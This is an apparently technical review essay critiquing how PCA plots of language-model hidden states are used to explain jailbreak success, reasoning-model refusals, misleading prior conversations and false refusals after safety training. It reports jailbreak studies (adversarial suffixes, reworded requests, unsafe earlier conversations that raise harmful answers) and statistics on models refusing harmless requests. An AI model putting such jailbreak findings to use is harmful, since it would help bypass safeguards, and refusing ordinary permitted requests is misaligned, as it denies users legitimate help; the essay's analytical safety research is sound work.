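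Lin and colleagues then measured how far each kind of prompt lay along the line from the harmful centre to the harmless one. In Llama-2-7B, unaltered harmful requests lay on average 6% of the way along. Requests with an automatically generated ending lay 20% of the way when the model refused or gave an unrelated answer, and 50% when it complied. That supports their view that successful prompts resemble harmless ones more closely. But requests that a second model had reworded lay 59% of the way even when they failed, further than the successful prompts with a generated ending. A position on this line therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every kind of prompt.

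Vicuna-7B fits the account less well. Its unaltered requests already lay 58% of the way from the harmful centre to the harmless one, while successful requests with the added ending lay only 8% of the way. The ending had moved them back towards the harmful centre, yet the model complied with 99 of the 100 requests that included it. The unaltered requests may have started so close to the harmless centre partly because they were commands from AdvBench, whereas the anchors were questions.

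Lin and colleagues argue that the anchor groups should differ in harmfulness and match in other respects, so that the leading components capture harmfulness. This is right for the anchors, but matching also removes differences in length and format from the anchor data, so the axes are unlikely to capture how new prompts vary in these properties. The anchor questions average about 14 tokens, whereas a batch of 12 questions in *Safety in Batches?* averages 906, so the plot may miss much of the difference between a batch and a single question.

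When the two groups are the same size, the anchor mean is halfway between their clusters. A new state that differs from the mean only in directions outside the plane appears at that midpoint, however far it is from the mean. A dot between the clusters may therefore represent either a request that the model treats as moderately harmful or a state unlike either group.

A simple check is to calculate how much of the new point's distance from the anchor mean the plot includes:

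share(*x*) = |*V*ᵀ(*x* − *a*)|² / |*x* − *a*|².

In *Principal component analysis*, Abdi and Williams (2010) note that this kind of measure, a squared cosine, is also meaningful for new points, which they call "supplementary observations". Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023), in a review with the same title, illustrate the geometry with a right-angled triangle whose corners are the mean, the point and the point's projection onto the plane. The longest side is the point's full distance from the mean, and the plot shows only the side that lies in the plane.

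Suppose a batch deviates from the anchor mean by 3 in the plane and by 9 outside it. The squared distance is 3² + 9² = 90, of which the plane captures 9, or 10%. The dot appears 3 units from the centre of the plot, but the state is about 9.5 units from the anchor mean. Moving the state a few units within the plane could take it from one cluster to the other while changing its full distance from the mean only slightly.

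The 10% captured for the batch is low compared with the anchors but high compared with a randomly chosen plane. For the anchors taken together, the captured share equals the explained variance, which is at least 67.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Hidden states in this model have 4,096 dimensions, according to *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), so a random plane captures on average 2/4,096, or about 0.05%. The axes in the example carry information about the batch, but they omit most of what distinguishes it from the anchors.

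Held-out anchor prompts provide a fairer comparison than the ones used to fit the axes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses the same ratio for ten-dimensional subspaces, fitting each on half of the samples and testing it on the other half. Without held-out prompts, some of the drop in the captured share could come from the fitting itself, because PCA adapts its axes to chance variation in the data. The same effect occurs in genetics when researchers project new people's data onto axes computed from other people. *Efficient toolkit implementing best practices for principal component analysis* found that the projected points shrank towards the centre, negligibly on PC1 and PC2 but strongly from PC5 onwards. With only 200 anchors in 4,096 dimensions, even the first two axes may be affected.

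A point with a low share can still be close to the anchors. Deviations of 0.3 in the plane and 0.9 outside it also give 10%, but that point lies close to the mean. A researcher should therefore compare the point's distance from the plane with the same distance for held-out anchors. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this distance to recognise inputs unlike the training data. In genetics, a new population probably lies outside the variation of the original samples, according to *A geometric relationship of F2, F3 and F4-statistics with principal component analysis*.

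*Safety in Batches?* reports the explained variance of the anchors but not the captured share of the batches, so the distance its plots omit is unknown. Computing the captured share would also be useful for other long inputs, such as prompts preceded by an earlier conversation. If the share is low, a different vertical axis may help. *NeuroBreak* (2025), a visual tool for studying adversarial prompts, uses a probe's harmfulness direction as the horizontal axis. It then removes that direction from the states and uses the direction of largest remaining variation as the vertical axis. Including the new prompts in this second step would probably make a large difference from the anchors visible.

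### Subtracting the original request

Another way to handle unrelated differences is to subtract the hidden states of matched prompts. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) subtracted the state of each harmful request from the state of the same request with adversarial wording. This removes much of what the two versions share, including the topic. They collected 25 kinds of adversarial prompt and 352 harmful requests, and measured four chat models at a middle layer and the last instruction token. They fitted PCA to the differences for the kinds of prompt that worked best on each model, so their axes describe how the prompts changed the state rather than where the prompts lay between harmful and harmless anchors.

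The differences clustered by kind of prompt, even for a kind whose added text was unreadable and different for every request. In the two Vicuna models, kinds with similar styles or themes also lay near one another, but this was less clear in Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Unsurprisingly, the clusters show that the model represents the form of the prompt, but they do not identify what makes it comply.

To answer that question, Ball and colleagues used a harmfulness direction, the difference in means between harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. Successful adversarial prompts usually had a lower cosine similarity with this direction at the end of the instruction than the plain requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Because the measured token belongs to the template and may reflect refusal, they also built a direction from the average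 over all tokens, which led to similar conclusions but generally smaller drops.

Prompts that lowered the similarity more did not consistently work more often. Of the two kinds of prompt that tended to lower it the most, one worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. Another kind lowered it less in Qwen1.5 14B but worked on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational and leave open whether the lower similarity causes compliance.

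The same subtraction would also work for batches. A researcher could replace the harmful question with a harmless one of similar length, leave everything else unchanged, and subtract the harmless version's hidden state from the original's. Most of the effect of the format should cancel out. If the difference pointed from the harmless anchors towards the harmful ones, the hidden state at the end of the prompt would still carry a trace of the harmful question, even if the batch lay among harmless prompts in the plot.

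## Reasoning models before they reason and before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and special tokens in the chat template mark where each part begins. A researcher can therefore measure the hidden state just before the reasoning and again just before the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* did this to explain why some models reason towards a harmful answer and then refuse. In its PCA plots, harmful and harmless prompts lie close together before the reasoning and much further apart before the answer. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) made the same kind of plot but found clearly separate clusters before any reasoning. The two papers share three authors and plotted some of the same models.

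### An answer without reasoning

The first paper, called the SARA study below after the training method it proposes, plotted three models. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-14B are older Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The third is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. With one PCA fitted to the standardised states of all four groups, the distance between the harmful and harmless centres grew from 18.6 before the reasoning to 49.6 before the answer in R1-Llama-8B, from 8.5 to 59.1 in R1-Qwen-14B, and from 15.2 to 64.1 in GPT-OSS-20B.

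The distance between centres ignores how widely the points scatter around them, and it covers only the two plotted dimensions. The researchers also compared full hidden states at every layer, using the cosine similarity of 500 pairs of prompts of each kind. In the deeper layers, harmful and harmless prompts were less similar to each other before the answer than before the reasoning, so the effect is not just a product of the two axes. Interpreting this drop also requires knowing how similar prompts of the same class are at each point, but the researchers measured this at both points only for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, they measured it only before the reasoning.

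To measure the hidden state "before the answer", the researchers placed the answer marker directly after the reasoning marker, which forced the model to skip the reasoning. Both hidden states therefore follow the same request, and their inputs differ only in the template tokens at the end. Leaving out the reasoning ensures that a sentence such as "I should refuse" cannot separate the classes by its wording alone. But the plots compare a model that is about to reason with one that has to answer at once, so they do not show how reasoning changes the hidden state.

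Opening words may also affect the comparison between the two positions, since refusals and helpful replies usually begin differently, whereas the first token of the reasoning may be much the same for every request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether that first token alone predicts a reasoning model's eventual refusal. Across four models, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. A final-layer plot would then show weaker separation before the reasoning than before the answer, even if the model had already distinguished the two kinds of request.

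### Refusal signals along the reasoning

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the final-layer state at the first reasoning token. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model, and 0.94 for GPT-OSS-20B with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. The probe used the first 100 principal components, whereas a plot shows two. Its labels record whether the final answer was a refusal, not whether the request was harmful, so the result does not measure quite the same separation as the SARA study. Still, it shows that a final-layer state can carry a good deal of information about the outcome before the model has written more than one token of reasoning.

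They then followed the separation through the reasoning. At each relative position *t*, they compared the mean state of runs that ended in refusal, *μ*_R, with that of runs that ended in compliance, *μ*_C:

*J*(*t*) = |*μ*_R(*t*) − *μ*_C(*t*)|² / tr *Σ*_W(*t*),

where tr *Σ*_W is the total variance within the groups. *J* was high at the start, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. The low middle does not mean that the models were undecided. When the researchers stopped the reasoning after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from that point, the answers mostly agreed. Their measure of disagreement is the average of 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. It was below 0.2 in every model, about the value for a model that refuses 5% or 95% of the time. Presumably the states in the middle vary mainly with what the model is writing at that moment, which leaves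 the outcome a smaller share of the variance.

Other models do change course near the end of their reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal probe on final-layer states at the last token and applied it to each token of the reasoning. For harmful requests, the refusal score in poorly aligned models rose, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. Suppressing a small set of attention heads that lowered the score brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models, so the drop seems to affect behaviour. However, the probe learned refusal from harmful requests in AdvBench and non-refusal from ordinary chats, so its score may partly measure harmfulness or style.

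This result is relevant to the SARA study's plots because R1-Llama-8B is one of the models in which Yin and colleagues examined the drop. They also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and increased refusals, and skipping the reasoning altogether is the extreme case of this. The plots may therefore show harmful and harmless requests as farther apart than they are when such a model reasons normally before answering.

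In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), the written reasoning supported refusals, whereas in the other study longer reasoning weakened them. Steering R1-Llama-8B away from refusal reversed 39% of its refusals when the reasoning stayed fixed, and 70% when the researchers removed it. The two results needn't conflict, since Yang and colleagues started from requests that the model refused. In either case, a hidden state measured without the reasoning omits something that affects the answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) avoids this problem by training probes on reasoning that the model generated, with labels from its actual behaviour.

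### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

The SARA study made its plots to explain a mismatch that it measures with the Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate, or DSAR. For each harmful request, one judge model checks every sentence of the reasoning. A sentence is safety-aware if it recognises the harm and uses that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A second judge decides whether the reasoning as a whole is safe. The reasoning counts as safe, *r* = 1, if it contains a safety-aware sentence or passes the second test. The answer counts as safe, *s* = 1, if the second judge finds it safe. Then

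DSAR = the share of replies in which *r* ≠ *s*.

A reply counts as a mismatch if its reasoning is unsafe but its answer is safe, or the reverse, though the first is more common. The automatic classification agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92 of 100 replies from R1-Qwen-14B.

The researchers tested five models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongReject and SafeChain. They ran each set once normally and once with an unsafe start to the reasoning already supplied. The table gives DSAR in per cent.

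| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, unsafe start | SafeChain | SafeChain, unsafe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

DSAR measures inconsistency between a model's reasoning and its answer, which isn't enough to show deception, despite the word "deceptive" in its name. A model may reason carelessly and then refuse out of habit, without misleading anyone. A low DSAR isn't necessarily good either, because a model whose reasoning and answers are both harmful would also score low.

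According to the SARA study, the weak separation before the reasoning may explain the mismatch, because the model reasons unsafely before it has clearly distinguished the harmful request, but has distinguished it by the time it answers. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit this explanation. Its harmful and harmless groups are 15.2 apart before the reasoning, between the figures for the other two models, and the distance then grows fourfold. Yet its DSAR on StrongReject is 0, compared with 23.6 and 26.2 for the others, so the plots don't show why those two models are inconsistent.

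The DSAR of 0 also depends on what counts as safe reasoning. Under DSAR, one safety-aware sentence is enough, even if the rest of the reasoning discusses how to carry out the request. Zhou and colleagues instead had a judge look for any unsafe content in the reasoning. The judge found some in 54.75% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to AdvBench requests, although none of the answers were unsafe, so those replies were inconsistent by that standard. The two figures are not directly comparable because the requests were different, but the DSAR rule probably accounts for much of the gap, since the model's reasoning contained a safety-aware sentence for 99% of StrongReject requests.

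### Rewarding the reasoning

SARA, short for Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful request, the reward is

*R* = ½ *R*_reasoning · (1 − *k*/*N*) + ½ *R*_answer,

where a separate model rates the safety of the reasoning and of the answer from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the number before the first safety-aware one. Suppose that the reasoning has 20 sentences, that five come before the first safety-aware one, and that the ratings are 0.8 and 1. The reward is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ = 0.8. If no sentence is safety-aware, *k* equals *N* and the reward can't exceed 0.5, however safe the answer. For harmless requests, the model earns more the less it refuses.

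The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and supplied a flawed start to the reasoning for half of the requests. They compared SARA with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, using the same training requests for both. The first three columns of results are for StrongReject with an unsafe start, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | DSAR | DSAR, ordinary SafeChain |
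|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, original | 53.4 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| with RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 | 3.7 |
| with SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, original | 32.9 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| with RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 19.5 | 4.2 |
| with SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 15.3 | 5.4 |

SARA did best when the reasoning had an unsafe start, though it gave slightly fewer safe answers than RECAP. On one set of harmless but sensitive requests, the share that R1-Qwen3-8B answered rose from 67.6% to 91.2%, so SARA did not work by making the model refuse everything. The measurement is partly circular, because the judge that identifies safety-aware sentences also supplied part of the reward. With two other judges, SARA still led RECAP by 15 to 18 percentage points in safety-aware reasoning when the reasoning had an unsafe start.

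The results only partly support the paper's explanation that rewarding only the answer improves the reasoning less than the answer. On ordinary SafeChain requests, RECAP reduced DSAR about as much as SARA did, although RECAP never rewarded the reasoning. The results fit the explanation better under an unsafe start. Training R1-Qwen-14B with RECAP but without the flawed beginnings raised safe answers from 53.7% to 92.7% and DSAR from 25.6% to 34.5%. Safety-aware reasoning also became more common, but it improved less than the answers. DSAR can therefore increase even when both the reasoning and the answers become safer.

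Nobody plotted the hidden states of the models retrained with SARA. If weak early separation causes unsafe reasoning, the harmful and harmless groups should be further apart before reasoning starts in the retrained models than in the original ones. If they aren't, SARA must have worked in some other way.

### Whether the two papers disagree

Zhou and colleagues also used 300 harmless and 300 harmful prompts and the final-layer state at the last token. They report well-separated clusters for plain prompts in four models. The SARA study shows weak separation before the reasoning in three of these models, so a difference in models cannot explain the disagreement.

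Different prompts might explain why the two studies' results differ. Zhou and colleagues sampled theirs from their evaluation set, which takes harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that models often refuse by mistake. If the two collections differ in style, that would help separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The SARA study does not name the source of the prompts in its plots. The studies may also have used different tokens. The SARA study measured at the marker that opens the reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues say only that they used the last token of the input. They also do not mention standardising the coordinates, which can change the components considerably.

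The choice of groups could be enough on its own. Let *τ* be the average difference between the SARA study's two points of measurement, *δ*₁ the difference between harmful and harmless prompts before the reasoning, and *δ*₂ the same difference before the answer. With four equal groups, the covariance matrix is

*C* = *W* + ¼*ττ*ᵀ + ⅛*δ*₁*δ*₁ᵀ + ⅛*δ*₂*δ*₂ᵀ,

where *W* is the average scatter within the groups. Three differences compete for two axes. Suppose that they are at right angles, with lengths 20, 8 and 12, and that the scatter has a variance of 1 in every direction. The variances along them are then 101, 9 and 19. The plot shows *τ* and *δ*₂ and leaves out *δ*₁, so the harmful and harmless prompts overlap completely before the reasoning, although their means are 8 standard deviations apart. In the real plots, part of *δ*₁ must lie in the plane, because the centres do not coincide, but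 its full size is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues measured all their groups before reasoning began. Their joint fit appears to combine the plain prompts with the same prompts after an earlier conversation. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts were the same in both conditions, its weight in the covariance matrix would be ¼ instead of ⅛. Their axes are therefore more likely to show this difference.

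Probes from the same paper suggest that the hidden states do contain the difference. Zhou and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 1,000 plain prompts to R1-Qwen-14B, and the probes classified 200 new prompts almost perfectly at nearly every layer. In the SARA study, the same model had the smallest distance before the reasoning, 8.5. The weak separation in that study could well come from the plot rather than the model. However, the probes might have relied on differences in style between AdvBench and OR-Bench, which can't be ruled out without knowing the prompts. Running both analyses on the same prompts, and training a probe at each point of measurement, would settle the question.

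### An earlier conversation

Zhou and colleagues mainly study what happens when an unsafe conversation precedes the request. With the longest conversations, the average rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 23% to 81% across the four models. In the plots, harmful and harmless prompts move in similar directions towards a shared region, and they move further when the conversation is longer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models come to represent harmful requests as harmless.

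But any earlier conversation makes the input longer and changes its format, which could shift both classes whatever the conversation is about. Zhou and colleagues did not try a harmless one. The 2024 study of safety prompts had the same gap, because it lacked a neutral system prompt. Let *b*₀ be the mean state of the harmless prompts alone, *b*₁ their mean after a harmless conversation of the same length and format, and *b*₂ their mean after the unsafe one. The shift in the plots splits into two parts:

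*b*₂ − *b*₀ = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁).

The first part is the effect of having any conversation, and the second is the effect of that conversation being unsafe. The plots show only the sum of these effects. Making the same comparison for the harmful prompts would show whether the two classes lie closer together after an unsafe conversation than after a harmless one.

Two other ways of presenting unsafe material also shifted both classes, but in R1-Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the shifts were roughly parallel and the classes stayed apart. These two models gave almost no unsafe answers under those conditions, which suggests that a shift common to both classes need not make a model comply. Earlier conversations full of needless refusals raised the average refusal rate for harmless questions from 17% to 41%, which suggests that content also affects behaviour. Zhou and colleagues did not plot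 hidden states for those conversations, although the comparison would have been useful.

They argue from their probes that the unsafe conversation selectively moves harmful prompts. They trained probes for R1-Qwen-14B on plain prompts, then applied them to prompts that included the conversation. Nearly all the harmless prompts stayed on the harmless side, and at most layers nearly all the harmful prompts were on that side too. But moving both classes equally would produce the same result. Suppose plain harmful prompts score around +4 on the probe and harmless ones around −4, with the boundary at zero. If the conversation lowers every score by 6, the harmful prompts end up around −2 and the harmless ones around −10. The probe then classifies both as harmless, although they are still 8 apart. A new probe trained on prompts that include the conversation would show whether the two classes remain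 separable.

The paper's comparison of cosine similarities is somewhat better evidence. Adding the conversation to harmful prompts made them more similar to plain harmless prompts in most layers. The plain prompts had no conversation, so shared text can't explain the increase. Still, a harmless conversation might have had the same effect, and cosine similarities computed without subtracting a mean can rise for reasons unrelated to harm.

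### Training against the shift

Zhou and colleagues propose a defence, ARCF, that adds misleading earlier conversations to half of the training requests but keeps the desired behaviour the same, so the model has to learn to stay safe and helpful regardless of the earlier conversation. ARCF works with several training methods. The table shows how well models trained with ARCF and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, respond safely to harmful requests after an unsafe conversation and answer harmless questions after a conversation full of refusals.

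| Model | Safe answers: original | GRPO | GRPO with ARCF | Harmless questions answered: original | GRPO | GRPO with ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 36.8% | 86.0% | 99.3% | 89.0% | 55.6% | 85.4% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 23.4% | 28.8% | 83.8% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 6.5% | 19.5% | 99.8% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 86.8% |

The average score on mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than two points in each model. ARCF was less effective with ordinary supervised training, and R1-Qwen-14B gave safe answers to only 56.8% of the harmful requests. The test conversations were longer than those in training but of the same kind, so these figures do not show how well the defence works against other kinds of misleading context.

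Zhou and colleagues plotted the hidden states again after training with GRPO and ARCF. The conversation still moved both classes, but the shifts were more nearly parallel and the clusters stayed further apart. This fits the idea that the loss of separation matters rather than the shift itself. They drew the arrows by hand, though, and report no angles or distances, which they could have calculated from the full hidden states.

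When the probe test was repeated on R1-Qwen-14B after ARCF, the probe recognised harmful prompts better than chance at many middle and later layers, but its results remained unstable with the longest conversations. If this was the GRPO version, as in the plots, the same model gave safe answers to 99.8% of harmful requests after conversations of that length. The model can therefore answer a harmful request safely even when a probe trained on plain prompts classifies the request as harmless.

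## Models before and after safety training

Zhou and colleagues plotted a model's hidden states before and after ARCF training. Such comparisons could show what safety training changes inside a model, but they are harder to interpret than plots of a single model. Retraining can alter the hidden states in ways unrelated to safety, and fitting a new PCA to the retrained model usually changes the axes.

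### Repetitive refusals

The small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined to help when asked "How can I smash my exam next week?" Liu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that repetitive safety data causes false refusals like this one (*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, 2026). In this data, varied harmful requests are paired with refusals in much the same words, so a model may learn to produce the stock phrase whenever a request looks alarming.

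They measured repetition with one-token entropy,

*H*₁ = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of all tokens that are token *t*. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up most of the text. It was 9.18 for the replies in WildJailbreak, a safety data set, and 12.05 for general instruction data. If the logarithm is to base 2, these values correspond to an even choice among about 580 and 4,240 tokens. Distinct two-token sequences made up 4.8% of all such sequences in the safety replies and 20.5% in the general ones.

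WildJailbreak was the most repetitive of the three safety sets by these two measures. The other two had entropies of 10.05 and 11.11. The fine-tuning experiments used the set with an entropy of 10.05, which is part of the public Tülu 3 collection, so the contrast in the training data was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### What FlowLens computes

To study the effect on hidden states, Liu and colleagues built a PCA-based tool called FlowLens. It takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt from every layer and fits one PCA to all of these states, so *N* prompts and *L* layers give a table of *N* × *L* rows. Elsewhere, the paper describes joining all the layers of a prompt into one long row, which is a different calculation. The prompts have no chat template or final punctuation, so the last token is the end of the request itself, not one of the post-instruction tokens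 where Zhao and colleagues found the coming decision.

Pooling the layers gives them common axes, but those axes mainly describe depth. In one example, the average length of the hidden states grew from about 9 at the first layer to about 942 at the last. Variance grows with the square of length, so the deepest layers can contribute thousands of times as much variance as the first. In the plots, the states form a smooth curve ordered by layer.

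FlowLens keeps three components because an estimate based on distances between neighbouring points put the dimension of the data at 2.98. To compare models, it uses only the third:

score = |*v*₃(model) · *v*₃(reference)|.

The score is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Taking the absolute value removes the arbitrary sign.

Liu and colleagues argue that FlowLens is stable because a small change to the prompts changes the covariance matrix only slightly, and so should barely move its eigenvectors. This holds only if the eigenvalues are well separated. When two are nearly equal, a tiny change can rotate their eigenvectors a long way or swap their order. They also tested stability by removing the question mark from 450 prompts. Positions on the first component correlated above 0.98 with the originals at every layer, whereas average cosine similarities between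 prompts changed drastically. But this test used the same axes for both sets of prompts and looked at the first component, while the score compares third components from separate fits, which are likely to be less stable.

### More safety data, more false refusals

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. Each model is scored relative to the one trained without safety examples, which scores 1 by definition.

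| Share of safety data | Score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

The score and the false refusal rate have a correlation of about −0.94 across all eleven mixtures. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because anything that changes steadily with the share of safety data would correlate with both. The false refusal rate is also 63% without any safety data, which the paper does not explain. The experiments do not separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of refusals. Rewriting the refusals in more varied language, while keeping the requests and the share of refusals fixed, could separate the two.

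The paper describes the change as variance concentrating on a few components. However, the score measures the direction of one component, not how much variance it explains. A score of 0.75 means that the third component has turned by about 41°, which could happen whether variance became more or less concentrated.

The proposed remedy, Variance Concentration Loss (VCL), adds a term to the ordinary training objective. It applies PCA to hidden states from a window of middle layers during training and computes

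*L*_VCL = −(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where λⱼ is the variance along component *j* and *d* is the number of dimensions. This is the explained variance of the first *k* components with a minus sign, so lowering the loss makes the variance more concentrated. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on excessive concentration, although the text around the formula says that the loss encourages concentration. If the formula is what the researchers ran, the remedy increases the property that their abstract holds responsible for false refusals.

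VCL raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score on XSTest, a set of harmless but alarming questions, from 0.51 to 0.86, where a higher score means fewer false refusals. DRO, the prompt-training method of Zheng and colleagues, reached 0.68. VCL also raised the scores on four safety benchmarks by 10 or 11 points each and changed general performance by at most one point. An 8-billion-parameter model's XSTest score rose similarly, from 0.56 to 0.89. The researchers say they repeated each experiment with three random seeds, but their tables do not show how much the results varied.

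### Training on disturbed hidden states

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied a form of training meant to make refusals more robust. In latent adversarial training (LAT), an optimiser looks for the small change to the model's hidden states that most damages its reply. The model then learns to reply correctly despite the change. If *f* is the part of the model before the disturbance, *g* the part after it and *e* the change, training seeks the weights that minimise

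max over |*e*| ≤ ε of loss(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *e*), *y*),

summed over training examples with input *x* and desired output *y*. The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. The researchers disturbed the fourth layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. For comparison, they used the original model and a version trained with disturbances to the tokens' starting vectors, called embedding training below.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and recorded hidden states at the last token of each. In PCA plots of layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, the two groups were less separated after latent adversarial training (LAT). They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, to the differences.

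| Version | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

Most of the increase after LAT comes from the second component. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates the representation of refusal, although they had expected the noise to disperse it.

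What the shares mean depends on a detail that the paper leaves out. Let δ be the average difference between harmful and harmless states. The pairs are essentially arbitrary (one sets a request about exploiting software against a request for health tips), so the scatter of both groups adds up in the differences. If both groups have the within-group covariance *W*, the matrix that SVD analyses is approximately

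δδᵀ + 2*W*.

If the average difference between the groups, δ, is large, the first component reflects it. But if the researchers subtracted δ first, as PCA does, δδᵀ disappears and only 2*W* remains, so the components would describe how requests vary within the groups. Even without this subtraction, the second component could reflect variation in topic or length rather than refusal.

### Why separate plots are hard to compare

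PCAs fitted separately to a model before and after safety training have their own axes and arbitrary signs. Their scales can also differ, so a wider gap between groups in one plot doesn't imply that the model distinguishes them better. For example, if safety training doubled the length of every final-layer state before normalisation, all the gaps in the plot would double, but the model's predictions would stay the same because normalisation removes the extra length. Plotting software can hide or exaggerate such differences by scaling each panel to its own data.

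In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) retrained Llama-2-7B-chat in two ways that compress its internal calculations into fewer dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts no longer separated clearly on the first two principal components of the final layer, yet both retrained versions still refused most harmful requests, even in tests designed to suppress refusals. The distinction may remain in directions outside those two components, or in a form that no straight line can separate.

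### Three better comparisons

Fitting one PCA to both versions' hidden states for the same prompts puts them on shared axes. The first axis may then mainly reflect the average shift between versions, as it can reflect the shift between two moments of measurement in plots of reasoning models. Subtracting each version's mean before fitting removes that shift. The plot can then compare the gaps between harmful and harmless prompts in the two versions, but it no longer shows how far the hidden states moved overall. A joint fit makes most sense when one version was fine-tuned from the other, because two models trained from scratch may not use their coordinates in the same way.

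Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, also ran the same prompts through both versions of the model, but they fitted a linear map from the hidden states before safety training to those after it and found the main directions of the change. In later layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first direction predicted refusals well, whereas the principal components of the safety-trained model's hidden states did not.

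Another remedy is to compare the subspaces spanned by the leading components. Put each version's first *k* components side by side as the columns of *V*₁ and *V*₂. The singular values of *V*₁ᵀ*V*₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, which *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses to compare weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, use a summary that for equal *k* is the average squared cosine,

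overlap = |*V*₁ᵀ*V*₂|² / *k*,

where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages *k*/*d* for random ones, or about 0.0015 for three components in 2,048 dimensions. If retraining merely swaps the second and third components, the overlap stays at 1, but the FlowLens score falls to 0. Angles say nothing about distances, however, and two versions can have the same subspace but very different gaps between harmful and harmless prompts.

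The remedy that addresses the gap directly is to measure it in the full space, relative to the spread within each group. Suppose that retraining changes a model as follows, with all values measured along the line between the group means:

| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between group means | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1 | 2 |
| Distance divided by standard deviation | 4 | 3 |
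| Share on the wrong side of the midpoint | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The retrained model has the wider gap but separates the groups less well (the last row assumes bell-shaped scatter).

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, found the reverse in WildGuard, a classifier of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the distance between the group centres at the last layer fell from 11.03 to 7.94, which alone would have suggested a loss of separation. Their separation score, which divides this distance by the sum of the two groups' spreads, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01 because the spreads also shrank. However, the score includes spread in many directions that do not affect how well the groups separate, a problem that testing a probe on held-out prompts avoids.

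WildGuard also shows that separation does not guarantee refusal. Its explicit refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, although the separation score did not fall. On larger sets of harmful requests, the failure rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### Whether concentration means safety

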